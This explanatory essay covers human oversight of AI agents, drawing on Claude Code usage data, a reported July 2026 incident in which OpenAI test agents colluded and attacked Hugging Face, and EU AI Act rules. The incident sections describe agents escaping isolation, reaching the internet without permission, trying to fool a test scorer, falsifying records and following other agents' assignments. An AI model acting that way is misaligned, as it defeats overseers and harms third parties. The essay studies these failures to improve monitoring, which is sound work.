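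The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that people approve 93% of such requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That figure alone doesn't show whether they are rubber-stamping, because it would be the right rate if 93% of the requests were fine. The important figure is how many harmful requests people approve. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting a request that the supervisor should refuse, much as airports add pictures of weapons to the screens of baggage scanners.

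Many users stop approving individual actions altogether. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

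Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but most of the interruptions seem to have had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The study doesn't show how many harmful actions users stopped.

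Agents also seem to get the least oversight on the work that is hardest to check. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't.

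Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest because it sells agents, but the arithmetic supports its argument. One alternative is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, the 20 agents would ask for approval about 44 times an hour. Refund agents would ask more often, since their job is to pay out money. Anthropic also hasn't tested whether people judge requests better when they get fewer of them.

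### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them hacking problems, some of them impossible, and had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

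The agents moved much faster than the people responsible for them. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack. The dates below come from METR, OpenAI's timeline, CyberScoop and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

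| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents' activity, but the run continues |
| 4 July | An internal service fails, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests |
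| 8 July | Agents start the main message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the main attack to trace it to its own agents. On 17 July it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details it had found in its investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

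METR's researchers could not have read all of the records they had in time. There were about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. One person would need 105 hours to read a record of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, and nearly 70 years of full-time work to read 1,300 records of that length.

But people had noticed some of this behaviour weeks earlier, so volume can't be the whole explanation. The leaders who handled the failed service in July didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

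A supervisor who can't react within hours needs software that pauses the agents first and then lets a person decide whether they may continue. The warning on 27 June led to no such pause. But false alarms would also interrupt the agents' work. If a monitor raised one false alarm for every 100 hours of an agent's work, it would stop 12 of 1,200 agents every hour. The incident suggests that pausing would have been worth these interruptions, but it is one case, and nobody knows whether a pause in June would have prevented the attack in July.

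### A good record

A clerk who has handled refunds well for a year will probably handle the next one well too, even if the customer words the request oddly. An agent's record is narrower evidence, because the agent may get one kind of refund wrong every time and its behaviour can change when a developer updates the model or the harness.

Scale matters as well. If an agent has made no mistakes in n independent cases, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

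3 / n

so 300 correct refunds suggest that it fails less than 1% of the time. A clerk with that failure rate who did 40 refunds a day would make a mistake every two or three days. Copies of an agent that handled 5,000 refunds a day would make 50 mistakes daily. The estimate also applies only to the same version of the agent and the same mix of refunds.

Some of the trust people place in a new version of an AI agent seems to come from using older versions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The increase was smooth even as new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that some users were gradually coming to trust the product.

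Results from one kind of work may not carry over to another. At the company that He and colleagues studied, using AI raised developers' output by 44% in collections of code started since 2022. In older collections the increase was about 12%, which was not statistically significant. These figures measure output rather than reliability, but a manager who had watched only the newer projects would have overestimated the gain on the older ones.

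The supervisor can check the agent better with a fixed set of test refunds than with the record. The set is grouped by kind, and she reruns it whenever the model, harness or instructions change. This would quickly expose a drop like the one Bjarnason and colleagues found between two harnesses. Each refund needs several runs. If an agent gets a refund wrong 10% of the time, one run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 20 runs have only a 12% chance. The tests can't cover cases nobody has thought of, so the supervisor should add any new mistakes she finds by sampling real work.

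### Asking an agent what it would do

Employers may learn nothing useful from interviewing an agent, since what models said about giving in to pressure did not predict what they did in a separate session. Interviews with people are somewhat informative, though less than most interviewers believe. An airline, for example, would learn more by giving the agent the instructions and tools it would have at work and testing it with a simulated customer.

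Agents must not be able to tell what such a test is measuring, because an agent that behaves well only where it expects a check could pass and still misbehave at work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident expected an automatic scorer to read their records, though OpenAI hadn't set one up, and at least 20% of those in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with the records.

Questions from the agent during a task may be more useful for oversight than its answers beforehand. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests it has some ability to recognise its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude Code offered the user a choice of approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before an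 action in about 11%.

An agent's written reasoning can also reveal a plan that an interview would not. This reasoning can leave things out, but METR found that the agents in this incident often wrote explicitly that they were trying to trick the scorer. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI now monitors its agents' reasoning more closely, according to Forlini.

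### Changing the instructions

When an airline changes its refund policy, it can tell its clerks and expect most of them to remember that the old policy no longer applies. An AI agent may keep pursuing its old goal, so it is safer to correct any saved notes and then give the agent the new policy in a new session.

The supervisor should then try a case in which the old and new policies require different actions. If the airline no longer refunds tickets more than 24 hours after purchase, a request made at 30 hours will show which policy the agent is following. A request made at two hours won't, because both policies allow that refund.

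A supervisor who checks only her own instructions may miss work that agents assign to each other. METR found that agents on the message board received assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it, sometimes through intermediaries.

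A person overseeing an agent may need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the agent reading anything. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the authority to act for someone from the power to keep an agent running. An airline that rents an agent can withdraw the agent's authority to issue refunds, but only the vendor can shut it down. The paper's argument is conceptual, without experiments, but the distinction is useful in practice. If the airline controls the agent's access to the payment system, it can end that access, and the agent can't issue any more refunds, whatever its context contains.

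### Agents that supervise agents

Two clerks may misunderstand different parts of a policy, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. Copies of one model share many of their errors and may join in the same misconduct. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% quickly took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model. They were also in contact with one another, so their behavior can't be attributed to the shared model alone, but a manager would expect more refusals from a group of 533 people.

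This is a problem for Zhang and colleagues' main recommendation that agents supervise other agents. In their scheme, "Agent for Agent", supervising agents follow working agents from the start of a task, through their decisions, to the feedback they receive. Zhang and colleagues compare it to constitutional checks and balances, which rely on independent regulators.

The proposal does solve the problem of speed. In METR's own investigation, three people had six days at OpenAI and couldn't have read the records themselves in that time. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have agents do most of the analysis, and say a similar investigation would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time.

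The analysis agents' results were useful but unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were investigating. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

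The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the agents lying, but couldn't rule it out. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of reports. At 400 words a page, that is at least 28 hours of reading, so the researchers still had a lot to read, though less than they had started with.

More checkers help only with mistakes they don't share. Suppose working agents make M mistakes, and all the checkers are blind to a share s of them. If each of k checkers independently catches a proportion d of the rest, the number left is

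M × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)^k)

If there are 200 mistakes and each checker catches 90% of those it can detect, one checker leaves 20 mistakes and two leave 2, provided they have no shared blind spots. If all the checkers are blind to the same 100 mistakes, one leaves 110, two leave 101, and adding more can't bring the number below 100.

Reviews of scientific papers give a rough idea of how much AI checkers overlap in what they find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. These figures suggest that a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than a person would, but they don't measure shared mistakes, because reviewers can also agree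 on a sound criticism. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

These differences favour using agents alongside people for oversight, and making the supervising agent as different as possible from the agents it checks. It could run on another company's model, although models from different companies share some errors. It could also use different evidence, such as the airline's payment records instead of the working agent's closing message. Working agents shouldn't be able to send it messages, given how readily agents in the Hugging Face incident helped one another. Planting known mistakes, including the kinds that working agents tend to make, is a way to measure what the supervising agent misses.

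Some supervision doesn't need a language model. For example, a payment system can reject every refund above the ticket price, no matter what anyone argues.

### Ways in which agents are easier to oversee

Operators can also run checks on agents that no employer could run on people. They can record everything an agent reads, writes and does, whereas a person would rightly object to having their every thought recorded. An investigation into 700 employees would have to rely on emails and memories, but METR had raw reasoning from nearly all the agents involved. It traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that its records included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

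A supervisor can give the same refund request to a hundred copies of an agent, change one detail, and try again with fresh copies that, unlike a person, won't remember the first request. If a new instruction prevents a mistake in the test, every copy can have it within minutes, whereas retraining a thousand clerks could take weeks. If a session has gone wrong, the operator can end it and start from a clean context.

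These advantages all depend on preparation. Zhang and colleagues claim that logs hold an agent's complete chain of decisions, but METR found at least 96 records in which agents had falsified the results of some of their own actions. These were small and obvious tests, and METR might have missed more skilful falsification. Resets had also deleted parts of many records. Logs are therefore more trustworthy if agents can't access the software that keeps them.

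The company that supplies the model may not have a full record either. Anthropic cannot reliably connect the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so an airline that wants a complete history has to keep its own.

Investigators can rerun an agent only if someone keeps it available. After the attack, OpenAI took the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting the main model involved. As a result, METR's researchers could read what it had done but couldn't test what it would do under other conditions. Resetting the agents would also have had limits, because the messages they had left on the board would have remained.

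### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts.

The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

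- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 adds that the organisations using these systems must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

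Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every action, so the article is compatible with the monitoring that Anthropic favours. (For some uses of biometric identification, though, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.) But a stop button is of little use to someone who learns of a problem nine days late, so meeting the requirement for a fast-moving group of agents would probably take automatic alerts and pauses as well.

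These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an EU law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that refunds air fares probably falls into neither group, so the airline would have to decide for itself how closely to watch it.
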